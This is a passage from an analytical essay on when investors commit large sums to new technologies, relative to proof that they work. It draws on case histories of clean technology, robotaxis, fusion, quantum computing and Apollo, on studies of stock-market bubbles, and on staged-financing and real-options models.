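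Many of the inventions worked in the laboratory. Solyndra, Nanosolar and Miasole made solar cells from a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium, and laboratories had shown that such cells converted sunlight into electricity efficiently. Nobody knew whether a factory could make them as cheaply as ordinary silicon panels, so investors were paying for large-scale production based only on a proof of principle. Chinese factories then flooded the market with silicon panels, and the price the newcomers had to beat kept falling. Josephson devices had lost to silicon transistors in much the same way. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, after the US government had guaranteed about $500 million of its loans.

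F. M. Scherer's advice to do the cheap test first was little help here, because the test that mattered required a factory. Investors had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to learn whether one of these companies had a chance, about ten times as much as for a software company. The table shows how much first-round investors got back from each kind of company.

| Kind of clean technology company | Returned per dollar invested |
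|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |
| Energy software | about $3.50 |
| Building or financing projects with proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other, such as waste processing and consulting | $0.20 |

Unproven science cannot fully explain the losses, because companies that built solar farms and similar projects with proven technology still lost three quarters of the money invested in them. Natural gas became much cheaper after 2008, and the financial crisis made it hard to borrow. Medical startups also had difficult science and expensive factories, but large drug companies often bought them before they had finished developing their products. Energy companies rarely bought clean technology startups, which left those startups with high financing risk in addition to their technical risk.

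The figures in the table probably make the investments look somewhat worse than they were. Gaddy and colleagues count a company as worthless if it went three years without new funding or a sale. They also leave out Tesla because its first round came in 2004. They estimate that round returned about 26 times the investment. But they count some biofuel companies as successes because early investors could sell before the shares collapsed.

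Investors soon became more careful. Shikhar Ghosh and Ramana Nanda found that venture firms were already moving away from radical ways of producing energy and toward software, efficiency, storage and transport, according to Global Venturing's *Venture capital troubles in clean energy* (2010).

### Self-driving cars since 2016

Self-driving cars had some striking demonstrations. In 2005 five vehicles drove themselves around a 132-mile desert course in a race organized by the Pentagon's research agency. Google started its own project in 2009, and in October 2015 it let Steve Mahan, who is blind, ride alone through Austin, Texas, in a car without a steering wheel.

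Many informed people thought the remaining work would take only a few years. West (2016), in *Moving forward*, expected driverless cars to enter the market by 2021. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* (2017) reported disagreement about the exact date but a consensus that wide use was years rather than decades away.

The usual figure for investment in the self-driving car boom, about $80 billion, is far too high. The Hill's *Driverless car investments top $80 billion* (2017) takes it from the Brookings Institution's count of 160 deals between August 2014 and June 2017. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (2017) reports that more than half of the total was Qualcomm's planned $47 billion purchase of NXP, another chip company, which Qualcomm abandoned in 2018. Another $15.3 billion was Intel's purchase of Mobileye, which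 was already selling cameras that help human drivers. Without these two deals, about $18 billion remains.

Nobody yet knew how the cars would handle rare events without a person at the wheel. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much driving it would take to find out. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in America. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a company would need at least that many miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no more deadly. By October 2016 Google's cars had driven about 2 million miles, almost all with a person ready to take over. Anyone could have done this calculation, just as anyone could have checked the claims about internet traffic in the 1990s.

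The early investors mostly did badly. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors bought the startup Cruise in 2016 for at least $1 billion, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, once predicted that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's permits. Traffic Technology Today's *GM pulls the plug on Cruise robotaxi project* reports that General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the business by the time it gave up in December 2024.

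Google's project, now a separate Alphabet company named Waymo, survived, and its technology eventually worked. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it operated in 15 American cities by late October 2026. That month, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now order a ride. Chinese companies have advanced about as fast. DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長* (2026) counts nearly 6,000 robotaxis in the United States and more than 6,700 in China. *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (Malinga, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Berg Insight that there were only 6,500 worldwide at the end of 2025.

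Using state data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Waymo's staff had to help a car remotely about four times for every hundred rides, and earlier in the year the company had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. In the third quarter, the cars drove 48 percent of their miles without a passenger. Those miles cost money and earn nothing, though some may be preparation for new areas.

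The remaining doubt is therefore mostly about profit. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, though these figures include other businesses. DIGITIMES values the combined American and Chinese robotaxi markets at $850 million for 2026, less than a tenth of what General Motors spent on Cruise.

Waymo also had its largest funding round after its cars worked. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion, nearly as much as everyone had put into the field in the three years to mid-2017, excluding the two chip deals. In October it took out its first loan, for $5 billion. The second wave of money thus came after the technology worked, as the claim predicts, but the first came before any car could carry the public without a driver.

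### Fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. For decades every fusion experiment used more energy than it produced. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a result physicists call ignition. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so the fusion energy was about one percent of what the facility had used. A shot in April 2025 yielded 8.6 megajoules, or about three percent of that amount.

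People often credit ignition with starting the rush of money into fusion companies. The Fusion Industry Association's yearly surveys do not support this.

| Twelve months to about July | New funding for fusion companies ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 2.6 |
| 2026 | 4.5 |

Investors put more money into fusion companies in the year before ignition than in all the years up to 2021, and then funding fell for two years. The largest early investment, $1.8 billion for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, came in December 2021, three months after the company successfully tested a powerful new magnet that should allow a much smaller reactor. Interest rates were also near zero. The magnet test and low interest rates explain the timing better than ignition does, especially since most fusion companies do not use lasers. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion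 firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 48 percent rely on magnets to hold the hot fuel in place, and 21 percent on rapid compression, usually with lasers. JET, a British machine of the magnetic type that closed in 2023, never produced more than about two thirds of the power used to heat its fuel.

Total funding for fusion companies reached $14.24 billion in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Totals differ depending on which companies are counted. ANS's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) reports that another survey's total was already about $15 billion in September 2025, 53 percent of it in the United States.

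A fusion power station would have to produce more electricity than it uses, hour after hour. A laser plant might have to fire about ten times a second, whereas the National Ignition Facility fires roughly once a day. Most designs burn tritium, a form of hydrogen so rare in nature that the plant would have to make its own from lithium. The inner walls would have to survive years of neutron bombardment. Andrew Holland, who heads the Fusion Industry Association, says companies still need government help with materials and the fuel cycle.

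Even so, 71 percent of the companies expect someone to sell fusion electricity by the 2030s, though they have an interest in saying so. Microsoft went further than most customers in 2023, when it agreed to buy power from one of the companies, Helion, with a target date of 2028. At the time, no fusion machine had generated electricity for the grid.

Fusion investors know that no fusion power station exists yet, so they cannot have mistaken a small success for proof, as the buyers of expert systems did. They invest because the electricity market is enormous and even a modest chance of supplying it could be worth a lot. But they have invested relatively little. Fusion companies have raised slightly less in total since the 1990s than the five largest builders of AI data centers are spending in one week of 2026.

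### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 and can influence one another in ways that ordinary bits cannot. For a few kinds of problem, such as simulating molecules, it should be far faster than any ordinary computer. But qubits make errors as often as once in a few hundred operations, and useful calculations need millions of operations or more.

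Error correction combines many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit and repeatedly checks them against each other. Each added qubit can also introduce errors, so the method only helps if the physical qubits are good enough. In December 2024 Google published a clear demonstration that its qubits were good enough. On a chip named Willow, its researchers enlarged a square patch of qubits from three on each side to five and then to seven, and each step cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest patch made about 1.4 errors per thousand cycles of checking.

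Reaching one error per million cycles would take about ten more steps of the same size, since the error rate has to fall by a factor of about 1,400. The patch would then have 27 qubits on each side and need 1,457 physical qubits, including the ones that check for errors, while Willow had 105. A useful machine would need hundreds or thousands of such logical qubits, and it would have to calculate with them, while Google's experiment only stored information in one. Better algorithms are also reducing the number of qubits needed. In 2019 Google's Craig Gidney and a colleague estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million physical qubits, and in 2025 Gidney reduced this to less than a million.

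The consulting firm McKinsey counted about $2.4 billion of investment in quantum startups in 2022, $1.3 billion in 2023 and $2.0 billion in 2024. Most of that money therefore came before Google's result. Larger rounds followed in September 2025, when PsiQuantum raised $1 billion, more than twice its largest earlier round, and Quantinuum raised about $600 million. Broader totals are a poor measure of investment in quantum computing. The $90.9 billion total in a sponsored GeekWire article (2026), for instance, also includes space, small nuclear reactors, humanoid robots and two other fields.

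### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Governments have paid much more at an equally early stage. President Franklin Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942, before anyone had produced a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists in Chicago produced one on 2 December, and Roosevelt gave final approval later that month. By then scientists had seen only specks of plutonium. The Army did not know whether it could produce enough uranium or enough plutonium for a bomb, so it built huge plants for both. In 1944 the designers at Los Alamos discovered that their simplest type of bomb would not work with plutonium, and they had to develop a much harder one.

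The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). An early estimate, which covered fewer years, was about $148 million.

Apollo cost $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took 0.4 percent of US GDP in their peak years. Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person into space. When President John Kennedy proposed a Moon landing that May, the United States had completed one human spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes. No one had joined two spacecraft in space or landed anything gently on the Moon.

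Both governments and investors can gain from being first, but a government can gain things that nobody could sell. If Germany had built the bomb first, the United States might have lost the war, so even a small chance of that outcome justified a large expense. An investor who comes second usually loses only the investment. The government was also the customer for both projects, which removed market risk, and it could pay for the next step out of taxes instead of finding new investors after every setback. When other people benefited from the research without paying, the country still gained, whereas a private company would have counted this as lost revenue.

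These advantages shrink when the public has to buy the product. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry considered too uncertain. It closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. Similarly, Japan's ministry could pay for the Fifth Generation computers but could not make companies want them. *Venture Capital and clean technology* (2018) reports that by the time of the clean technology boom, confidence in governments' ability to pay for long-term projects was faltering, and that policymakers were looking to venture capital instead.

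Very large companies, like governments, can sometimes fund a technology for years before it works. Gries and Naudé built a mathematical model of investment in AGI, in which breakthroughs and setbacks arrive at random. They concluded that the search for AGI may be too long and expensive for most private firms, which would leave it to governments and a few giants such as Google. In self-driving cars, Alphabet supported Waymo for eleven years before Waymo took outside money, and few independent startups could have waited that long.

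### Why the money came early

| Case | Main reason for paying early | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Success in narrow jobs seemed to prove the general case | Limits it |
| Clean technology | Success in the laboratory seemed to prove that factories would pay | Limits it |
| Self-driving cars, 2016 | Supervised test drives seemed to prove that the cars could drive alone; the prize was also very large | Limits it |
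| Fusion and quantum computing | A large prize at long odds, with help from cheap money in 2021 | Refutes it, for fairly small sums |
| Fifth Generation, Manhattan Project, Apollo | A public purpose | Limits it to private investors |

Informed people who are persuaded by a demonstration can still be wrong. Investors in self-driving cars in 2016 had waited for a demonstration, as had most buyers of expert systems. These cases are consistent with the claim that large investment follows a demonstration, but they weaken the idea that a surge in investment shows how near a technology is. Someone judging by the investment in 2016 would have expected driverless taxis in many cities by about 2021, roughly five years too soon.

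Investors always believe something, so a determined defender of the claim could find a "demonstration" behind any surge in investment. Clean technology is the doubtful case, because people knew at the time that the new factories had not yet matched the cost of silicon. Fusion is a fairer test, since everyone agrees that nobody has built a working power station. It shows that investors do sometimes pay before proof, but the weaker claim that they rarely pay their largest sums before it still holds. That weaker claim also fits the small amount that South Devon's shareholders lost on the atmospheric railway.

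Cheap money mattered for fusion, though it is not the main reason in any row of the table. Fusion funding fell by two thirds between 2022 and 2024, as interest rates rose, even though the field's most famous result came in the middle of that period. This supports Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument about plentiful money, but cheap money cannot explain the recovery after 2024, when rates were still far above their 2021 level.

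## What studies of many technologies found

Railways fit the claim that large investment follows a demonstration, but fusion does not fit it. A few examples, which can be chosen to suit an argument, cannot show which is typical, so some researchers have studied dozens or hundreds of technologies. Most wanted to know why share prices soar and collapse, rather than when investment arrives. A company's share price can triple without the company building anything, so these studies test the claim only indirectly.

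### Why radio had a bubble and insulin did not

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch criticize earlier researchers for studying bubbles without comparing them with cases where a bubble could have formed but didn't. Similarly, a breeder who learns that winning racehorses ate more oats than vegetables can't tell whether the oats helped unless he also knows what the losing horses ate.

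Goldfarb and Kirsch's main sample is 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970. They took these from economists who study long waves, which are rises and falls in growth that last for decades. After fitting their explanation to the 58, they tested it unchanged on 30 newer technologies, such as the internet and keyhole surgery. The 88 technologies mentioned in the publisher's description of their book are the two samples combined.

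They call a large rise in prices followed by a large fall a "boom and bust episode". They count it as a bubble only if many inexperienced investors also entered the market and people told a recognizable story about the technology.

In their view, four factors make a bubble more likely. The essential one is uncertainty, especially about who will profit. In the early 1920s, American department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, while the Radio Corporation of America broadcast programs to sell radio sets. Nobody knew whether broadcasters, set makers or transmitter makers would profit, so investors could find reasons to buy shares in all of them. Investors had less to guess about with the telephone once the US Supreme Court had upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents.

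To speculate on a new technology, investors also need pure-play shares, meaning shares in companies whose business depends mainly on that technology. Insulin began saving the lives of diabetic children in 1922, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it. One likely reason is that its main American manufacturer, Eli Lilly, sold many other medicines and did not offer shares to the public until 1952.

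The remaining factors are a good story and novice investors. It was easier to tell an exciting story about human flight than about Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. Novices are more likely to believe such a story because they don't realize how much they don't know. During the internet boom, many professional investors were also new. Venture investors with less than five years in the business made 10 percent of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 percent by 2000.

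The emphasis on uncertainty is compatible with the idea that investors come when risk has fallen, if technical risk has fallen while market risk is still high. In 1880 it was clear that electric lamps could light a street, but nobody had invented the electricity meter, and companies did not know whether to charge for each lamp, for the current or by subscription.

Electric lighting also provides the book's best evidence about what causes bubbles. On 29 April 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and mostly kept their shares, which hardly anyone traded. In London, the same lamps helped to start a bubble. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorized capital in the first five months of 1882, and in mid-May the company with the British rights to Brush's system lost £600,000 in market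 value in three trading days.

Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute much of the difference to the stock exchanges. London listed any security that people wanted to trade and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay, so they could buy shares they could not afford and hope to sell them before the money was due. New York listed mainly large companies and required payment the next day. The evidence that the technology worked was the same in both countries, so it cannot explain why only Britain had a bubble. It may still explain why both countries had electric companies to invest in, since Cleveland's businessmen also put money into Brush's company and its competitors.

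The evidence about novices and stories is weaker than the evidence about uncertainty and pure plays, because Goldfarb and Kirsch built novices and stories into their definition of a bubble. They would not count a boom and bust among experienced investors, so the bubbles they identified were bound to include novices. British railways fit this part of the theory poorly, because merchants pledged far more of the capital than the women and clergymen whom people later blamed. Goldfarb and Kirsch do not call any combination of factors necessary or sufficient for a bubble, and they devote part of a chapter to technologies that, according to their theory, should have had bubbles but did not.

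In 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant applied their test to AI in the magazine *Wired*. Goldfarb told him that AI had all four factors and gave it 8 on a scale from 0 to 8. This score is a serious warning to anyone buying AI shares, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will keep improving, because radio also had a bubble and became part of daily life. The test also explains share prices better than it explains construction, because the managers who approve data centers at Amazon and Microsoft are not novices, though they may be wrong.

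### How often booms end in busts

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It defined a bubble as a rapid rise and then a decline in the share prices of the companies that brought an innovation to market, and found bubbles in 73 percent of cases. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* gives the count as 37 of the 51.

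Bubbles were larger for more radical innovations and for those that the public could easily see when they went on sale. They were also larger when other companies could make products that added to the innovation's value. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) cites smartphones and apps as an example.

The companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and raised more money when the bubble was larger. High share prices can therefore bring investment, as well as proof, because a company whose shares have tripled can raise the same sum as before by selling a third as many. Some people who invest after a demonstration may be responding to other investors' enthusiasm rather than to the demonstration.

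Sorescu and colleagues also found that investors who held the shares from the beginning of a bubble to the end earned more than the market risks they took would explain. They conclude that the innovations created value in spite of the bubbles. But these investors bought before prices rose, and someone who bought the same shares at the peak could have lost heavily.

William Gildea's much larger study covers nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. According to Warren and Gildea, he found some 200 booms in which companies built a lot of physical plant, and about three in four ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. Examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s.

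His three in four is the share of build-out booms that ended badly, while Sorescu and colleagues' 73 percent is the share of innovations that had a bubble. If each of his booms involved a different technology, about 150 of the 800 technologies, or only 19 percent, had a boom and a bust. The difference between 19 and 73 percent probably comes largely from the samples. Sorescu and colleagues studied innovations that had become famous, and also counted bubbles that involved little construction.

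By the same arithmetic, around 600 of Gildea's technologies appear never to have had a build-out boom. A technology that has been shown to work may therefore not attract a large build-out, although some of the 600 may never have needed much plant. Warren and Gildea do not state how Gildea chose the technologies or how large a rise counts as a boom. Those choices matter because a low threshold for a bust would include the ordinary ups and downs of risky shares. The median fall of 58 percent suggests that most of the busts were more serious than that.

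### Deutsche Bank's forecast for AI shares

In December 2026, Deutsche Bank published a study of 19 general-purpose technologies over more than two hundred years, from railways to semiconductors. 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026) describes five signals the bank's analysts used to judge whether enthusiasm for a technology's shares had gone too far.

| Signal | Present for AI? |
|---|---|
| The leading shares have doubled in two years | Yes |
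| They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50 percent over that time | Yes |
| Share prices, relative to long-run average earnings, are over 1.5 times their 20-year average | Yes |
| An index of the leading shares weighted by company size has beaten an equally weighted one by 25 percent in two years | No |
| The number of leading shares has doubled in three years | No |

In past cycles with three signals, prices fell by a median of 67 percent from peak to trough after adjusting for inflation. That median is based on at most 19 cycles, and probably far fewer. The three signals may also be closer to one signal than to three independent ones, because shares that have doubled in two years have probably also beaten the market and become expensive relative to earnings.

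Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, counts growing stock market concentration among the warnings. But according to 中金在线, AI companies made up about 30 percent of the value of the hundred largest American companies, down from 37 percent in 2025. Railways once made up nearly 80 percent, in a much less varied economy.

The analysts also estimated when AI shares might peak. Shares in earlier information technologies did best against the market in the first few years. Their lead was typically greatest about 5.4 years after the technology went on sale, and by year ten they had lost half of it. 中财网's *200年股市研究警示：AI投资黄金期2027或结束* (2026) reports that the analysts counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which puts the peak for AI in spring 2028.

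This estimate comes from only seven technologies, so the median of 5.4 years is the time one of them took to peak. Three peaked sooner and three took longer. The estimate also depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from June 2020, when OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to software developers, would put the peak in November 2025.

Even if the date is correct, it would apply to share prices relative to the rest of the market, not to spending or to AI itself. The bank's analysts accepted that a technology and the shares of companies behind it may mature at different times. They also noted that earlier shakeouts usually followed a recession or a shortage of finance, and they expected neither soon.

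### From demonstration to boom

None of these studies was designed to measure how long investors waited after the demonstration. Sorescu and colleagues started looking for bubbles when a product went on sale, and Deutsche Bank also measured from that point. The histories of four technologies in the studies give a rough idea of the delay.

| Boom | Demonstration | Start of the boom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
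| Electric lighting, Britain | 1879 (Brush's lamps in Cleveland) | 1882 | 3 years |
| Bicycles, Britain | 1885 (Rover safety bicycle) | 1896 | 11 years |
| Nuclear power, United States | 1957 (Shippingport power station) | 1966 | 9 years |
| Aviation, United States | 1908 (the Wright brothers' public flights) | 1927 | 19 years |

The dates for lighting, bicycles and aviation refer to company shares, and the date for nuclear power refers to a jump in reactor orders, so these booms are not quite the same as the surges of investment measured for railways and AI. Still, all four came after the demonstration, which fits the claim. The gaps between demonstration and boom vary too much to help much in forecasting the next one.

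Technical doubt alone does not easily explain the longer gaps. John Dunlop patented the pneumatic tire in 1888, and it made bicycles much more comfortable, but the bicycle boom began eight years later. By then the Bank of England's lending rate had been at 2 percent for two years, which fits Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument about plentiful money. American utilities knew from 1957 that a nuclear power station could supply the grid, but they ordered reactors in large numbers only after General Electric offered in 1963 to build one at a fixed price. They seem to have wanted proof of the cost, though the offer was only a manufacturer's promise.

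In aviation, the length of the delay depends on which flight is taken as the demonstration. Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris in May 1927, and Goldfarb and Kirsch report that 127 aviation companies then sold shares to the public. Measured from his flight, there was hardly any delay. But John Alcock and Arthur Brown had flown nonstop across the Atlantic in 1919, and engineers already knew before Lindbergh's flight that airplanes worked. Congress had also opened airmail to private carriers in 1925, which gave the new airlines a paying customer.

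Goldfarb and Kirsch would call Lindbergh's flight a coordinating event, one that aligns many people's beliefs at once. Their other examples include President Polk's speech about gold in California and Netscape's sale of shares, which drew attention to internet companies but showed nothing new about how well browsers worked.

### The technologies that never worked

A small example shows how far forgotten failures could distort the record. Suppose there are 100 new technologies, of which one in ten can be made to work. Investors invest heavily in 30 of them before anyone knows which will work. They wait for proof on the other 70, then invest heavily in those that succeed.

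| | Large investment before proof | Large investment after proof | No large investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology works | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Technology never works | 27 | 0 | 63 |

Of 37 large investments, 30 (81 percent) came before the technology was proven. Only ten of the technologies succeeded, and in seven of those cases investors waited for proof. A historian who has heard only of the successes will therefore find that investors usually waited. If the historian also looks for booms only after a technology has gone on sale, they may miss the three early successes and find only late investment.

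The example counts technologies rather than dollars. If each early gamble cost $1 billion and each build-out after proof cost $20 billion, investors would have spent $30 billion before proof and $140 billion after it. Most of the money would have come late even though most of the large investments came early. A complete list of failures would therefore disprove the stronger claim, that investors usually wait for proof, but the weaker claim, that they rarely spend their largest sums before proof, could still be true.

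Sorescu and colleagues' sample has this bias, because an innovation had to reach the market to be included. The same team's earlier paper, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), used a similar rule for its 16 innovations. Deutsche Bank's sample is probably the most selective, since a technology becomes general-purpose only by succeeding across most of the economy.

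Goldfarb and Kirsch avoid half of the problem by including technologies that had no bubble, so they can ask why some technologies had bubbles and others didn't. They also include some commercial disappointments, such as the Wankel rotary engine, which many carmakers licensed but few sold in large numbers. But economists had listed all 58 innovations because they seemed important in hindsight, so an invention that absorbed a large investment and never worked would be unlikely to appear. Gildea's 800 technologies could include many such failures, but readers can't tell how many without knowing how he selected them.

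A fair test would start from a list made before the results were known. Gaddy and colleagues came close in their study of clean technology. They began with companies that had raised a first round of funding and followed them whether or not they survived, so their list includes the failed solar companies that a history of successful technologies would leave out.

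## Why investors wait for proof

Lists of technologies can show how often investors waited for proof, but not whether waiting was sensible. Economists have studied that question with models in which investors know the odds and try to make as much money as they can. In several of these models, investors invest late, but for different reasons, and the reason matters for predicting when they will invest.

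### A project paid for in stages

Suppose a company has an idea for a new battery. The research costs $10 million and has one chance in ten of succeeding. If it succeeds, the company can build a factory for $1,000 million, which will return $1,500 million. If it fails, the factory would be worthless. The table shows what investors gain or lose, in millions of dollars.

| | Research fails (9 in 10) | Research succeeds (1 in 10) | Average |
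|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for everything at once | −1,010 | +490 | −860 |
| Pay in stages | −10 | +490 | +40 |

Investors who pay for everything at once usually end up with a useless factory. If they pay in stages instead, they build the factory only if the research has succeeded, so they gain $40 million on average from the same technology at the same odds.

On a successful project, investors spend 99 percent of the money after the proof. The figure is still 91 percent if we include the money spent on the nine failures for every success. The investors in the example are rational and not especially cautious. They accept a nine in ten chance of failure because each failure costs them only $10 million.

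The date when investors commit money is better evidence of what they believed than the date when they spend it. A factory is built last even when investors have no doubts, but doubt affects when they commit to paying for it. Investors who were sure of the battery could promise the whole $1,010 million on the first day and lose nothing by it. If the battery had a one in ten chance of working, the same promise would turn an average gain of $40 million into an average loss of $860 million.

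Paying in stages helps only if the test is cheap. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives a similar example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. It loses $10 on average. A test that comes out well one time in ten, and raises the chance of success to 10 percent when it does, is worth up to $89. By the same arithmetic, the battery research is worth up to $50 million. If the only convincing test were a $300 million trial factory, nobody should start. Investors in new solar panels were in roughly that position.

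In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out a rule for when to continue funding a project with many stages. Investors who can stop at any stage can avoid the worst outcomes without giving up the best ones, so they should sometimes continue even when the expected benefit is less than the remaining cost. The more uncertain the benefit, the lower its expected value can be and still justify continuing. If the benefit's standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the expected remaining cost, investors should continue for a while even when the new technology will probably be worse than the old one.

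Their formula assumes that doubt falls in proportion to the remaining cost, but they note that F. M. Scherer thought it often falls more slowly. In the battery example, all the doubt disappears after 1 percent of the spending, a convenient but extreme assumption. After spending most of the money, railway promoters were still learning what their lines would cost and how many people would use them.

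Staged financing explains why investors pay for the factory late, but not why they would put off the research. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, points out that a company learns how hard a technical job is only by doing it. In his example, a project will pay $2.80 when finished. The first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of finishing the job. If it doesn't, finishing costs another $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so the project seems to lose 20 cents. But the company can give up instead of paying the $4, so starting the first phase gains 40 cents on average.

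An investor acting alone should therefore either pay for the proof or drop the idea. Waiting makes sense only if someone else may supply the proof, or if the remaining doubt is about something other than the technology.

### Proof that somebody else pays for

Now suppose that five firms could build battery factories once the research result is public, and that they would share the surplus of $500 million equally. The firm that pays for the research has one chance in ten of gaining $100 million. That chance is worth $10 million, which is what the research costs, so the firm expects to gain nothing. Each of the other four expects to gain $10 million without paying for the research. The project is still worth $40 million in total, but all of it goes to the firms that waited. If a sixth firm could also build factories, the firm that paid for the research would lose money on average.

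This benefit to others is called a spillover. In 1830, for example, the promoters of the Edinburgh and Glasgow railway nearly tripled their passenger forecast after reading the Liverpool and Manchester's results, though they had paid nothing toward the Liverpool line or the trials at Rainhill.

A patent that kept out all four rivals would give the researching firm the whole $500 million if it succeeded, and restore its average gain to $40 million. Real patents usually protect less because they cover a particular method. Rivals still learn that the problem can be solved, which makes looking for another method much less risky.

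Secrecy can work as long as rivals cannot take the product apart and copy it. But a company that needs $1 billion from outside investors has to show them some evidence, and some of those investors may talk to its competitors.

A head start is often more realistic. If the firm earned $200 million before its rivals arrived and then shared the remaining $300 million equally with them, success would be worth $260 million and the firm would gain an average of $16 million from the research. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) describes high-technology companies that earn temporary profits in this way until others copy their products. Knowledge that only a few people have can also provide a head start. The ImageNet contest showed everyone that neural networks worked, but Google still had to outbid its rivals for the three researchers who knew best how to build them.

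A government that counted the gains of all five firms would pay the $10 million, which is the usual argument for research grants. The early internet fits this pattern, since the American government paid for most of the open network while companies such as IBM preferred closed networks.

### Waiting after the technology works

Spillovers can explain why nobody pays for the research, but investors may also wait after the research has succeeded. American utilities waited years after a nuclear power station had supplied the grid before they ordered reactors in large numbers. Suppose the battery research has succeeded, and only one company has the right to build the factory. The factory still costs $1,000 million and is worth $1,500 million on average. Next year the company will learn whether demand is strong or weak, which are equally likely. The factory would be worth $2,250 million if demand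 is strong and $750 million if it is weak.

If the company builds now, it gains $500 million on average. If it waits a year and builds only if demand is strong, it gains $1,250 million half the time, or $625 million on average. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $125 million in lost income and interest. This $125 million is the option value of waiting, which exists because the company cannot recover the money it spent on a factory that nobody needs.

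Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) includes the cost of delay in a similar example. A widget factory costs $800, and the price of widgets, now $100, will change next year to $150 or $50 and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now gains $300 on average, while waiting a year gains $386. Building at once would make sense only if the factory cost $642 or less. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later made this approach standard in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

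In practice, news about demand keeps arriving. McDonald and Siegel therefore let the value of the finished project change at random all the time, like a share price. They found that a company should build when the value V reaches a threshold

V* = I × b / (b − 1)

where I is the cost of building and b is the positive solution of

½σ²b(b − 1) + αb − r = 0.

Here σ² is the yearly variance of changes in value, α is the expected yearly growth in value and r is the interest rate. Suppose the value has no trend, the interest rate is 2 percent and the variance is 0.02, so the value typically moves by about 14 percent a year. Then b is 2, and the company should wait until the factory is worth twice its cost.

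The battery factory is worth only one and a half times its cost. On these assumptions, the right to build it is worth about $563 million if the company waits and $500 million if it builds now. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Case | Threshold, as a multiple of cost | Build the battery factory now? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate 2%, variance 0.02, no trend | 2.0 | No |
| Variance doubled to 0.04 | 2.6 | No |
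| Interest rate raised to 5% | 1.6 | No, but nearly |
| Value expected to fall 5% a year as competitors arrive | 1.2 | Yes |
| 5% chance each year that a rival's invention makes the project worthless | 1.5 | Yes, just |

Investors wait longer when demand is more uncertain, but less when the research is more uncertain. Competition also shortens the wait. *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information* finds that the fear that a rival will invest first can push the investment threshold down toward the point where a project breaks even, so a race may end the waiting.

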